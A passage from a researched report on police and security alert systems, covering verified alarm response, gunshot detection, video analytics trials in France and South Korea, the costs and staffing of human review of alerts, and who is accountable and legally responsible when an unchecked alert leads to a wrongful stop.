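The range is very wide. Cities may have differed in what they accepted as verification or how strictly they enforced it, so requiring a check doesn't guarantee a thorough one.

Milwaukee's results are the most straightforward. The police chief told a city committee that in the first six months after the change, the false share of alarms fell from 97 to 78 per cent and police saved 5,331 hours of work, the Marquette Wire reported. The genuine share therefore rose from about one alarm in 33 to more than one in five.

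Salt Lake City's figures are harder to explain. The Salt Lake City Police Department responded to 9,439 alarms in 2000 and 898 in 2001, but about 99 per cent were false in both years. The number of valid alarms fell from 64 to five. If guards had been filtering out false alarms and passing on real burglaries, the valid share should have risen. Perhaps police recorded confirmed burglaries as ordinary burglary calls, and most of the remaining alarms were panic or hold-up alarms that needed no eyewitness. Some real burglaries may also have stopped getting a police response. The published counts don't show which explanation is right, but police clearly spent less time on alarms either way.

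### Whether burglars took advantage

Burglaries in Fremont, California, rose slightly after the city stopped answering unverified alarms in March 2005. The city recorded 385 from April to July, compared with 364 in the same months of 2004, according to SecurityInfoWatch. The 6 per cent rise could easily be chance, so these early figures don't show that burglars break in more often once they know police won't come straight away.

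Blackstone and colleagues later estimated that verified response had reduced burglaries in Salt Lake City by 26 per cent. They used a synthetic control, which combines data from similar cities without the policy to estimate how many burglaries Salt Lake City would have had without it. The difference between that estimate and the actual number is the effect of the policy, provided that no other difference between the cities explains it.

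That is a big assumption for a single city, especially one then preparing to host the 2002 Winter Olympics. Only ten cities had enough alarm data for the study, and the researchers had to fill in some missing years. Faster responses also seem unlikely to have prevented a quarter of all burglaries, since police had been answering only about 60 valid alarms a year. Private guards and police freed from false alarms might have deterred some burglars. The evidence is good enough to conclude that burglary didn't surge, but a 26 per cent fall needs confirmation from other cities.

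The alarm industry opposed the policy. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, 65 per cent of Salt Lake City voters in a survey the industry commissioned thought police should respond without waiting for verification. In the same survey, 78 per cent thought burglars would be less likely to attempt a break-in if police were certain to come. But voters' opinions are poor evidence of how burglars behave, and police were not certain to come quickly under the old system. SIAC (2013), an alarm industry group, makes the better argument that good alarm management can cut unnecessary calls without giving up the police response. Salt Lake City's experience with fines and permits suggests that this is difficult.

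Cameras make verification much easier than it was in 2000, when a burglar alarm company had to send a guard across town. An operator with video can often see in seconds whether anyone is there. If checking a burglar alarm was worth 15 minutes of a guard's time, a video alert can probably wait for someone to open the clip.

### Gunshot alerts that people have already reviewed

A human check is limited by what the reviewer can see or hear. Some alarm companies listen to live sound from a building before calling the police. London's Metropolitan Police found in 2006 that 80 per cent of alarms verified this way were still false, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

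Gunshot detection has a similar weakness. When ShotSpotter's microphones pick up a bang, its software works out the location from small differences in when the sound reached each microphone, and judges whether it was a gunshot. Company employees then listen to the recording, look at the shape of the sound wave and decide, usually within a minute, whether to alert police.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by Chicago's Office of Inspector General, covers 50,176 of these reviewed alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun-related crime for 4,556 of them, or 9.1 per cent. New York City's comptroller found in a 2024 audit that police confirmed a shooting after 8 to 20 per cent of alerts, depending on the month.

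Some of the other alerts may have been real gunfire rather than fireworks or car exhausts. People who fire a gun into the air may leave before police arrive, officers can miss a cartridge case in the dark, and revolvers don't eject any. The company says its system is 97 per cent accurate, but that figure depends on police reporting the system's mistakes, and officers who find an empty street often can't tell whether the alert was wrong. Nobody knows the true precision, but it is probably somewhere between the police figures and the company's.

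Whichever explanation is right, police arrive expecting gunfire and usually find no sign of it. The reviewers can't do much about this, because a recording of a bang doesn't show who fired, at whom, or whether anyone is hurt. An operator who could turn a nearby camera towards the sound would often know more than a trained listener.

### New Orleans went around its own reviewers

New Orleans police already had a process for checking face matches, but for two years they also used a system that bypassed it. A 2022 city ordinance limited facial recognition to searches for specific suspects in violent crimes. Officers had to send an image to a state centre, where trained examiners compared it with a database. At least two examiners had to agree before reporting a match.

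Project NOLA, a private non-profit in New Orleans, ran its own network of cameras with live facial recognition. From early 2023, when its software matched a passer-by to someone on a watch list, an app automatically sent the person's name and location to police officers' phones. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 while the department checked whether they complied with the law. The Washington Post revealed the arrangement the following month.

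Project NOLA had publicised dozens of arrests in which its cameras played a part, but there seems to be no published count of wrong matches or of people whom officers stopped and let go. Reviewers who check alerts leave a record of the ones they dismiss, as they did in the French trial. Alerts that go straight to phones leave no such record unless somebody asks officers to write down every useless one, and apparently nobody did this for Project NOLA's alerts.

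New Orleans and Baltimore County each had a working human check, but alerts could also reach police by a second route that bypassed it. The principal in Baltimore County used that route by accident, whereas officers in New Orleans had installed an app. A force that wants to know whether people review its alerts should therefore look at every way an alert can reach an officer, including phone calls, group chats and other organisations' apps.

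### The twenty-minute claim

Companies that sell detection software often say that people watching screens miss most of what happens after about 20 minutes. The best-known source is a 1999 guide to school security that Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories wrote for the National Institute of Justice. She said that most people's attention had fallen "well below acceptable levels" after 20 minutes of watching monitors. She was referring to experiments at Sandia about 20 years earlier, but gave no figures from them.

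A more precise version is that operators miss up to 45 per cent of activity after 12 minutes and up to 95 per cent after 22. These figures usually trace to a 2002 article in *Security Oz*, an Australian trade magazine. It is not clear what experiment, if any, produced them.

Attention does decline, but careful experiments show a much smaller effect than missing 95 per cent of events. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published a study in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and a little over a quarter in each half-hour after that. Missing a quarter of events would still be bad for a control room.

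Watching a pointer on a dial is also much simpler than watching a wall of street cameras, where the number of screens is a problem from the first minute. The number of screens is a stronger reason to use detection software than fatigue is.

### Why reviewers miss rare events

Reviewers who open a clip only when an alert arrives don't need two hours of unbroken attention, but they may miss real incidents if these are rare among the alerts. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30 per cent, because people who almost never find anything get used to answering "no".

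Many reviewers of police alerts also rarely see one that matters. Fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that reached Baltimore County's schools needed police, and about 1 per cent of the Paris transport operator's closed-zone alerts were relevant. If reviewers there behaved like the people in the experiment, they would wrongly dismiss almost a third of the alerts that mattered. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most such misses disappeared when people could correct an answer they had given too quickly. Letting operators easily reopen a clip should therefore help.

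A control room can also measure the problem. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons among the real X-rays to test screeners. A police force could add staged clips to the queue of alerts and count how many its operators dismiss. This would cost little, and it would show when reviewers were getting so many false alarms that they had stopped looking properly.

### When people agree with the software

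Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and accept a false alarm because the software raised it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. About two thirds of the students with the aid followed its advice when it was wrong and the instruments contradicted it. They also responded to only 59 per cent of the events the aid failed to point out, compared with 97 per cent for students without one.

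The first error matters for operators who still watch live feeds, because they may come to rely on alerts and overlook a fight in plain view that the software hasn't flagged. The second may have happened at Omnilert, where the software had given a 90 per cent probability that the object was a gun, according to the students' lawsuit. A reviewer who knows that score is likely to look for features of a gun, such as a barrel and a grip.

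But the district's reviewers received the same alert and dismissed it, so automation bias is not inevitable. The image may just have been ambiguous, and Omnilert's staff may have forwarded a doubtful case rather than risk missing a school shooting. Researchers could test this by showing the picture to people who don't know what the software decided and asking them what the boy is holding. A control room could do this routinely with a sample of its alerts. For serious alerts, it could also hide the score until the operator has given an opinion.

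Fear of blame can also make operators forward too many alerts, because an operator may lose her job if she dismisses an alert about a real gun but has followed procedure if she forwards one about a crisp packet.

### Making the check count

A human review needs to finish before the response becomes dangerous. At Kenwood there was enough time, because the review took two minutes at most and the first officer arrived 19 minutes after the alert. If a patrol car is only a street away, the dispatcher can tell officers that nobody has confirmed the weapon and ask them to wait out of sight until someone has.

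The reviewer also needs a clear image, or some other way to find out what is happening. In Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, alerts go only to the security team. Its director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that he can usually send a picture to the principal, ask who the pupil is, and contact the parents if the object was a toy. The principal shares what she knows about the child but doesn't have to decide whether to call the police. Stoddard says the district has had no false positives, which is hard to believe unless he doesn't count alerts that his team resolved.

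Someone must have the authority to cancel an alert, and no one else should be able to override that decision alone. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the Kenwood students, proposes that designated reviewers should have to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This rule would have stopped the principal's call if the officer who took it had known the rule. It would also add a delay when the reviewers were wrong and the person at the scene was right, so it shouldn't apply to someone who can see a gun herself.

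Finally, the cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert. Suppose reviewers correctly dismiss a share *c* of false alarms, and police take no action on a share *t* of those dismissed. The check then prevents a response to *c* × *t* of all false alarms. With 1,000 false alarms a year, *c* at 99 per cent and *t* at 95 per cent, police would still respond to about 60. Perfect reviewers would reduce that only to 50, but raising *t* to 99 per cent would reduce it to about 20. Once reviewers are good, money is better spent on improving the cancellation than the review.

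Baltimore County first responded mostly with training. In November 2025 it retrained administrators and police partners, and reminded school officers of the procedure for after-hours calls. The inspector general also recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. These changes seem more promising, because a principal who believes there is a gunman outside her school may not remember her training.

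The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law would go further and have every cancellation logged automatically in the dispatch system. Dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. With such a log, a dispatcher who searched for Kenwood's name would have seen that three people had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal called. A district can test such a system by sending a dummy alert, cancelling it, and asking each recipient a few minutes later whether the alert is still active.

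## Staff, skills and money

Detection software can watch live feeds in place of staff, but people still have to set up each camera, review alerts, go to the scene, repair equipment and test whether the software works. A police force that stops reviewing alerts no longer needs staff for that job, but it creates more work in most of the others.

| Work | If nobody checks alerts |
|---|---|
| Watching live feeds | No change, since the software does this either way |
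| Calibrating each camera | Grows, because a badly drawn zone now sends out patrols |
| Opening alerts | Disappears from the control room, and officers find out at the scene |
| Responding on the ground | Grows with every false alarm |
| Maintaining cameras, servers and networks | Much the same, though faults become more urgent |
| Auditing the results | Grows, because operators no longer record which alerts were wrong |

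### Who handled the French alerts

The French railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains and only a few dozen people to watch them, according to the Comité d'évaluation. It added no staff for the trial, because early tests had produced few alerts. Eight video operators handled the trial's alerts alongside their usual work, and three colleagues ran the project. At 30 seconds each, SNCF's 989 alerts during the Olympics would have taken a little over eight hours.

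Cannes had a much harder time at its film festival, where nine municipal police officers took turns at the alert screen, one at a time, for 13 days and nights. They handled 25,639 alerts, an average of one every 44 seconds, and still fell behind. The rules allowed only police officers to do this job for a town, so Cannes couldn't use the civilians who normally watch its cameras. It had to keep officers indoors when it would have preferred them on the street.

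The Paris police also found it hard to spare an operator just to monitor alerts, which they said was a full-time job. The software's design added to the work. Alerts made no sound, so someone had to keep watching the screen for them. The software also didn't produce the log of alerts that the law required, so the operator kept a spreadsheet by hand.

Staff also have to be close enough to respond, as RATP's teams were when they halved their response time. SNCF did not use the software in stations where nobody could arrive in time, since an alert about a person crossing the tracks is little use if the nearest guard is several minutes away. Removing human review would shorten that wait by perhaps half a minute, so having a guard at the station would help more.

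### Calibration is never quite finished

SNCF set up 420 detections on 316 cameras for the Olympics, because some cameras had to detect more than one kind of event. It ran about 300 cameras at a time, under 3 per cent of the 11,000 in its Paris-region stations. Adding cameras would have required more servers, licences and calibration. The supplier had to visit two to six times for each of SNCF's six rounds of calibration.

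Some settings also need changing during an event. At the Roland-Garros tennis tournament, a Paris police operator adjusted the alert thresholds several times before they made sense for the people on duty. The police concluded that they needed someone free to concentrate on this during events.

A zone drawn on the image works only if the camera stays still. If a repair or an accidental knock moves the camera, a technician has to calibrate it again. The same problem arises when an operator turns the camera or zooms in, so the Paris police recommended reserving fixed cameras for the software. But an operator who can't zoom in on a dark object will find it harder to tell whether it is a gun. Cannes has 997 cameras, but most can move, and it used only 17 in the trial.

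The French rules added to the work by requiring an interior ministry official to be present during calibration. In *Mise en œuvre de la loi du 19 mai 2023*, a report for the Sénat, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) recorded users' complaints that this limited the time they could spend on calibration. Unless the official was there, SNCF's operators could not switch off detection on a camera that kept raising false alarms.

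### What the software cost

The French trial cost about €886,000 in contracts with suppliers. The interior ministry paid first, and the other users had to reimburse it.

| User | Contract cost | Most cameras in use at once | Cost per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP | €385,000 | 300 | €1,280 |
| SNCF | €238,000 | 300 | €790 |
| Paris police | €222,000 | 190 | €1,170 |
| Cannes | €41,000 | 17 | €2,400 |

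The last column divides the contract cost by the number of cameras, so it is only a rough guide to what a permanent system would cost. Cannes paid the most per camera, probably because a small system still needs its own server and a supplier on call. These figures exclude wages, and the Paris police alone had about 20 people, including engineers and technicians, preparing the project before the Games.

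SNCF's seven interventions therefore cost about €34,000 each before wages. That is a lot for finding someone in a closed tunnel, though perhaps not for finding the person under the Eurostar train. Permanent use would spread the set-up costs over more interventions, but SNCF would have to keep paying for licences and recalibration.

### South Korea's intelligent cameras

South Korea is trying the same thing on a far larger scale. In 2011 a government ministry recommended that local governments bring their cameras together in integrated control centres (Chung, 2017, *A Study on the Policy Advice of Integrated CCTV Control Center*). By 2023 public bodies ran 1.76 million cameras, according to a government technology sheet, *스마트시티 통합 플랫폼* (2024).

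Another government sheet, *지능형 선별 관제 시스템* (2023), recommends 50 cameras per operator. Staffing one seat day and night takes at least 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. Watching every public camera at that load would therefore take about 148,000 operators, which no government is likely to pay for.

Control centres have operated well above that load. Park reported in *Gwangju City CCTV Integrated Control Center Plays a Key Role* that Gwangju had 89 operators working in shifts for 6,593 cameras in 2020. Only about 21 operators could be on duty at once, so each had over 300 cameras. Heo reported in *Gwangyang City, CCTV Integrated Control Center Plays Key Role* that the smaller city of Gwangyang had 17 staff and two police officers for 1,011 cameras in 2021. If the same share of the 17 staff were on duty at once, each had about 250 cameras. No comparable national figure for 2026 seems to be available.

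The government's answer is "selective monitoring", in which software picks out the feeds where something seems to be happening and shows them to an operator. The English version of the sheet, *AI based Selective Monitoring System* (2023), says this lets a control centre cover more cameras with an appropriate number of staff. So the aim is mostly to avoid hiring more people, and operators still check what the software finds. Cheongju plans to do the same. The city will add software to 8,000 cameras between 2027 and 2030 to look for fights, collapses and flooding, and operators will check the alerts, according to 안 (2026), in *청주시 ‘AI 대전환’…CCTV·민원·버스까지 활용*.

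Cheongju has budgeted 26.2 billion won for this, or about 3.3 million won per camera. Local governments paid an average of 4.3 million won for each new camera they installed in 2024, going by the totals in Financial News' *Korean-style surveillance society?* (2025). Adding detection therefore costs about three quarters as much as installing a camera. (The same article's headline gives 3.5 trillion won for all new cameras from 2019 to 2024, but its detailed figure is 1.46 trillion, which fits the 2024 spending much better.)

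Conversion to AI monitoring has been uneven. Seoul planned to convert about 160,000 cameras by 2026, and in February 2026 it was spending 27.1 billion won on cameras with generative AI, according to the OECD's *Seoul Deploys Generative AI CCTV to Enhance Urban Safety* (2026). But in 2024 only 699 of the 4,657 cameras in Songpa, a Seoul district, had AI monitoring, according to Asia Economy's *Songpa-gu Expands '5000 Eyes' CCTV to Combat Crime*. Incheon plans to raise its share of AI cameras only from 17 per cent to just over 20 per cent by 2028, according to Asia Economy's *Incheon City to Install and Replace 2,500 CCTV Cameras by 2028*.

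### What South Korea reports as success

Korean cities publish successes but rarely say how many alerts it took to produce them. Seongnam credits its control centre with spotting 12 emergencies early, according to 장 (2026), in *성남시, CCTV 338대 추가 설치…위급상황 12건 조기 발견해 시민 안전 지켰다*. According to Gim (2025), in *'Smart Security' at the Center of Gumi City CCTV Integrated Control Center*, Gumi reported 266 arrests made in real time with more than 5,000 cameras but didn't say that software had detected any of the crimes. The OECD entry on Seoul mentions far fewer false alarms but gives no figure, and its summary is AI-generated.

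The government's technology sheet says that after Daejeon linked its control centre to the police and fire services, crime fell by 6 per cent, and 15 per cent more fire engines arrived within seven minutes. That might be a good reason to share video with emergency services, but it isn't evidence about automated detection.

The Korea Internet & Security Agency certifies detection software nationally by running it on prepared videos of events such as intrusions, fights and falls. This should exclude products that can't recognise a staged fall, but a short set of videos can't show how many false alarms a city will get in an ordinary month. Buyers could also confuse this certificate with the one for cameras' protection against hacking. According to 배 (2026), in *행안부 CCTV 43%가 미인증…대통령기록관엔 중국산 수두룩*, 43 per cent of the 7,636 cameras belonging to South Korea's interior ministry and its agencies lacked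 the hacking-protection certificate.

The next uses will probably need more human judgement. 서울신문 reported in *침수 위험·유괴 의심 상황, AI가 실시간 대응 나선다* (2026) that the interior ministry is developing a model to detect suspected child abductions. A stranger dragging a crying child to a car can look just like a tired parent doing the same, so operators may need much longer to check each of these alerts than one about a flooded underpass.

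### When dropping the check saves time

Suppose a force gets 200 alerts a day, an operator needs 30 seconds to check each one, and every undetected false alarm occupies two officers for 20 minutes. Suppose also that 79 per cent of the alerts deserve a response, the share that were correct in RATP's closed zones.

Checking all 200 alerts takes an operator one hour and 40 minutes. Without the check, officers respond to 42 false alarms and spend 28 hours on them. Correct alerts don't affect the comparison, because officers respond to them either way.

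In general, if a check takes *c* minutes and a false alarm wastes *w* minutes of officers' time, dropping the check saves time when the precision *p* satisfies

*p* > 1 − *c* ÷ *w*

Here *c* is 0.5 and *w* is 40, so the break-even precision is 98.75 per cent. If reviewers took 44 seconds per alert, as the Cannes officers did, it would still be 98.2 per cent. England's stopped-vehicle radar has an official precision of 95 per cent, which would be below the break-even point if each false alarm sent out two officers instead of switching on a sign.

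The result is more sensitive to how many alerts officers can deal with in one trip. If false alarms came in clusters of ten and officers made one trip for each cluster, *w* would drop to 4 minutes and the break-even precision to 87.5 per cent.

So far the operator is someone already on duty who has time to spare. A force that has to create a new post pays for 24 hours a day, however few alerts arrive. Two officers lose that much time between them on 36 false alarms, so dropping the check saves time whenever there are fewer than 36 a day:

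| Alerts a day | Time spent checking | Precision above which dropping the new post saves time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 minutes | 10% |
| 100 | 50 minutes | 64% |
| 200 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 82% |
| 1,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 96.4% |

The labour argument for unreviewed alerts is therefore strongest for small forces with few alerts and nobody in the control room at night. But such forces could also share an operator. If five towns, each with 40 alerts a day, split the cost of one post, the break-even precision, above which skipping review saves money, rises from 10 to 82 per cent for each town.

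Precision here must mean the share of alerts worth sending officers to. In RATP's closed zones that share was under 1 per cent, below every figure in the table. The calculation also counts only working time. Including harm to people whom officers wrongly stop, and the risk that officers on a wasted trip arrive late at a real emergency, would raise the break-even point. But if an alert only triggers a recorded announcement, a false one wastes no officer's time, so dropping the human check saves labour at any precision.

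### Who can tell whether the software works

Setting a threshold requires a technician's knowledge of how changing the threshold affects the score, and an officer's knowledge of whether eight people outside a particular exit at midnight are unusual. Few people have both. Cannes got better results later in 2024 partly because the national police assigned someone who knew the town and its officers.

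Training in the French trial was short. RATP's staff had about an hour on the software, the Paris police had two hours, and SNCF's operators had three two-hour modules, including one on ethics that the railway added. Cannes gave a day's training before each event. This training was enough for staff to learn the software, which most found easy to use, but a few hours can hardly prepare anyone to test a supplier's claims.

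France's interior ministry had specialists at the national testing laboratory, the LNE, test five competing products twice on videos the ministry had made for the purpose. But detection performance in those tests counted for only about 22 per cent of each bidder's overall mark, while price counted for 40 per cent. A small police force could hardly organise laboratory tests, but it could try a product on its own recordings for a month before paying for it.

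Local training data might help too. Gwanak, another Seoul district, is feeding more of its own footage into the ministry's pilot system to reduce false alarms, according to Asia Economy's *Gwanak-gu Significantly Expands 'Intelligent CCTV' to Alleviate Everyday Safety Concerns*. But software that keeps learning needs more testing, because earlier results may no longer apply.

A fall in accuracy is easy to miss when a camera sends few alerts. Suppose 80 per cent of a camera's alerts have been correct, and then new street lighting reduces that to 60 per cent. About 12 of the next 20 alerts would be correct, instead of about 16. If accuracy had not changed, 12 or fewer would be correct only about 3 per cent of the time, so a supervisor who saw that result would have good reason to call a technician. But at five alerts a week, it would take the supervisor a month to collect 20.

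Missed events produce no alerts, so staff cannot find them by checking a sample of alerts. They would have to watch the video itself, and 1 per cent of a day's video from 300 cameras takes 72 hours to watch at normal speed. For simple events, staged tests like those the French evaluators wanted take less staff time. If each test took ten minutes, one employee working five hours a week could test all 300 cameras in ten weeks.

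## Who is accountable for an alert that nobody checked

Suppose a city connects gun-detection software to the cameras at its bus station and sends the alerts to its dispatchers without an operator reviewing them first. A man pulls a folded umbrella out of his coat. The software gives the object a score of 0.66, above the alert threshold of 0.6, and "person with gun, north entrance" appears on a dispatcher's screen. She radios it to patrol. An officer arrives 90 seconds later, sees the man holding something dark and shouts at him to drop it. The man turns round to see who is shouting, and the officer knocks him down and breaks his wrist.

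Several people could have prevented this, and they knew different things:

| | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | In its own tests on wet nights, nine in ten gun alerts were false | Told the city, or set a higher threshold for rain and darkness |
| Police department | In a month's trial, 46 of 50 alerts were false. It had since lowered the threshold because the software missed a staged gun, and it left out the human check to avoid paying for a night post | Kept the check, or told officers to treat every alert as unconfirmed |
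| Dispatcher | The label and the location. She had no video and no score, but knew from experience that these alerts were usually wrong | Said that the report came from software and that nobody had looked |
| Officer | The words "man with a gun", and a dark object he saw for a second or two | Stopped further away, behind cover, and watched for a moment |

The officer had about two seconds to decide, and nobody had told him that the alerts had an error rate. The people who knew the rate had made their own decisions months earlier.

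### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fairly take the blame for some of the errors that learning machines make. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the instructions, which set out what the machine will do. If someone burns down the house with a candle, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, its maker is.
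3. Nobody can read off what a neural network has learned. People can only test it, and a machine that keeps learning in use may change after the tests.
4. Neither the maker nor the user can then predict what the machine will do, so neither has enough control.

The supplier and the police department could have predicted that most gun alerts on wet nights would be wrong, even though neither could have predicted that this umbrella would score 0.66. Matthias argues in a footnote that a statistical fact about a machine doesn't help to settle who is responsible, because it is no guarantee against errors. That seems wrong here, because if they could have predicted that most of these alerts would be wrong, not knowing which ones is no excuse.

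His rule about instructions leads to the same conclusion. If the supplier has told the city that most alerts will be false, a false alarm is part of normal operation, and the city is responsible for what follows. If the supplier didn't tell the city, he allows in another footnote that a seller who doesn't properly disclose a product's dangers may be responsible for having sold it.

He also considers having a human expert confirm each result. This wouldn't help in his example, software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, because the software is there to replace the missing expert. Police video is different because almost anyone can tell an umbrella from a pistol if the picture is clear, so a department that leaves out the check has usually decided not to pay for it.

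There can still be cases where nobody is accountable. Suppose the supplier had tested the software thoroughly, nearly every alert in the trial had been correct, and then a new illuminated sign made wet umbrellas glint like metal. Perhaps nobody should have foreseen that. Matthias says that when an accident is nobody's fault, society bears the cost. The city could do this by paying for the man's treatment and lost wages without making him prove that anyone was to blame.

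The gap also widens if the software keeps learning on site. The two French products didn't, so the software tested in May was still the same in December. A department whose software changes every week knows less about it, but the department also chose to use software that changes.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worried more that the wrong person would be blamed than that nobody would. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

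One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators misread the situation and shut off pumps they needed. Headlines blamed human error. The dispatcher at the bus station is in a similar position because she has to act on a label without seeing the score or the picture.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how rules can shift blame to a human operator. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the aircraft. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. But under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so any failure after that is attributed to the pilot. A detection company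 could similarly shift blame to the police if its contract requires them to verify every alert, even though the company knows they have nobody to do it.

Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and its automatic braking was switched off. Coverage turned towards the safety driver after video came out of the driver looking down. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. At the bus station, the officer's body camera would record him knocking down a man carrying an umbrella, but there would be no footage of the meeting at which his superiors lowered the threshold.

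The person closest to an accident is not always the one blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the press took an interest. After the Kenwood case, too, the students sued the company and the county as well as individual officials.

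The theory also does not excuse everyone closely involved in an accident. The officer had little control over what he heard, but he controlled how near he went and how much force he used. In the M4 case, the van driver was still driving, and the jury convicted him despite the broken radar. Elish writes about how the public, mainly in America, assigns blame, not about who is legally liable.

### Choosing to use the software is also a decision

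A common reply to both theories is that whoever chooses to deploy a system remains responsible for it. Although the police department couldn't control individual scores, it decided whether to send an armed officer on the basis of a score alone, and it had the trial results when it made that choice.

I find this reply mostly right, though being responsible can mean two things.

A department may have to explain why it used unchecked alerts and pay for the harm they caused, without deserving blame. If the alerts were usually right and had saved several lives, using them might have been a reasonable decision even though it harmed one man. He would still have carried a risk for everyone else's benefit, which is a good reason to compensate him.

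It is harder to identify the person inside the department who made the decision. The council bought the software, a technician set the threshold, a deputy chief approved the change and a finance officer cut the night post. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, calls this "the problem of many hands". A department can largely solve it in advance by having one named official sign off on the threshold and the decision to skip the check, on a page that also lists the trial's error figures.

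In the bus station case, most of the responsibility belongs to the department, because it knew that 46 of 50 alerts had been false and still sent alerts out. The supplier shares the responsibility if it withheld its own test results. The dispatcher should have said where the report came from, but departments need to train dispatchers to do this or show them the wording on screen.

### Whether an alert can justify a stop

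American police may briefly detain someone if they reasonably suspect that person of a crime. They need specific facts, but much less than a 51 per cent chance of being right. Most of the relevant rulings concern gunshot alerts.

In *United States v. Rickmon* (Flaum, 2020), a divided federal appeals court upheld a police stop in Peoria, Illinois. At 4:40 one morning, ShotSpotter reported two shots and then three more on a short dead-end street. The dispatcher relayed the alerts, along with reports of cars leaving and a man running. About five and a half minutes after the first alert, an officer stopped the only car he saw there. Terrill Rickmon was in the passenger seat with a bullet wound in his leg and, under the seat, a pistol he couldn't legally possess because of his criminal record.

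Flaum doubted a single alert would have been enough. He compared ShotSpotter to an anonymous tipster and relied on the other facts, such as the emergency calls, the danger, the empty street and the short time since the shots. Diane Wood, the dissenting judge, replied that virtually nothing connected the shots with that car. The officer had admitted he would have stopped any car on the street. *Bang!*, a law review article discussing the case, argues that police increasingly use these alerts to create suspicion where none exists.

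If a gun alert from a camera is also like an anonymous tip, the man with the umbrella has a strong case. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. He did have one, but the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the tip alone didn't justify stopping and frisking him. More than half of American states let most adults carry a handgun in public without a permit, so even a correct gun alert may not indicate a crime.

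A court should ask how video software performed on the cameras in question, because its test scores may not carry over from other cameras. The rule for drug-sniffing dogs would therefore be a poor one for this software, though suppliers would probably prefer it. Under *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a court can presume that a dog is reliable if it has done well in controlled tests, but the defendant may challenge this.

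In May 2026, Pennsylvania's highest court had a chance to discuss whether gunshot alerts are reliable. The Innocence Project (2025) had urged it to require proper empirical testing before treating an alert as reliable. The ACLU argued in its *Commonwealth v. Foster Amicus Brief* (2024) that ShotSpotter's methods were faulty and subjective and produced inconsistent results. But nobody at the original hearing had presented evidence about accuracy, so the justices took the gunshots as real.

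In *Commonwealth v. Foster* (Dougherty, 2026), the court then upheld the stop by five votes to two. A Pittsburgh officer had reached the address 10 to 15 seconds after a second alert, at about two in the morning. Jamar Foster and a woman in his car were the only people there. She was moving about and grabbing things, and he walked away towards a house. Dougherty accepted that each of these facts alone might not have been enough, but ruled that together they were.

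In her dissent in *Commonwealth v. Foster*, Donohue (2026) saw nothing suspicious in a woman reaching for her purse or a man walking from his parked car to a house, which left his closeness to the alert as the only ground for suspicion. She argued that police had good reason to think somebody had fired a gun, but not that Foster had. A video alert could address this objection better than a microphone can, since the picture may show whom the software flagged, but there would still be doubt about what that person is holding.

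Some judges would accept weaker evidence when the suspected crime is more serious. Three justices took this view when Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a stop after a gunshot alert, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022). If courts applied this view to cameras, police would need the least evidence for stops based on gun alerts, which do the most harm when wrong.

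The closest ruling on cameras concerns number plates. In *United States v. Porter*, Smith (2026) held for another federal appeals court that a plate-reader alert was enough on its own to justify stopping a car in Gautier, Mississippi, because the alert was linked to an arrest warrant for aggravated assault. Porter took the case to the US Supreme Court that July. Even if the ruling stands, it doesn't transfer easily to alerts about fights or guns. The plate alert was based on a warrant that people had issued for a named man, and the officer had run the plate through a computer himself before the stop, whereas an unreviewed gun alert is based only on the software's score. No court seems to have ruled yet on a stop based solely on event-detection video.

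Smith cites the rule that police may rely on a colleague's bulletin only if it rests on facts that would themselves justify suspicion, so a dispatcher's confidence can't make up for a weak alert. Flaum refused to count an emergency call in Peoria that the dispatcher had never passed on to the officer. An operator who sees a gun on the video therefore has to tell the officer before the stop.

### Who would pay for the broken wrist

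Courts usually respond to an unlawful stop by excluding the evidence that police found. A man who was carrying only an umbrella would have no evidence to exclude, so he would have to sue.

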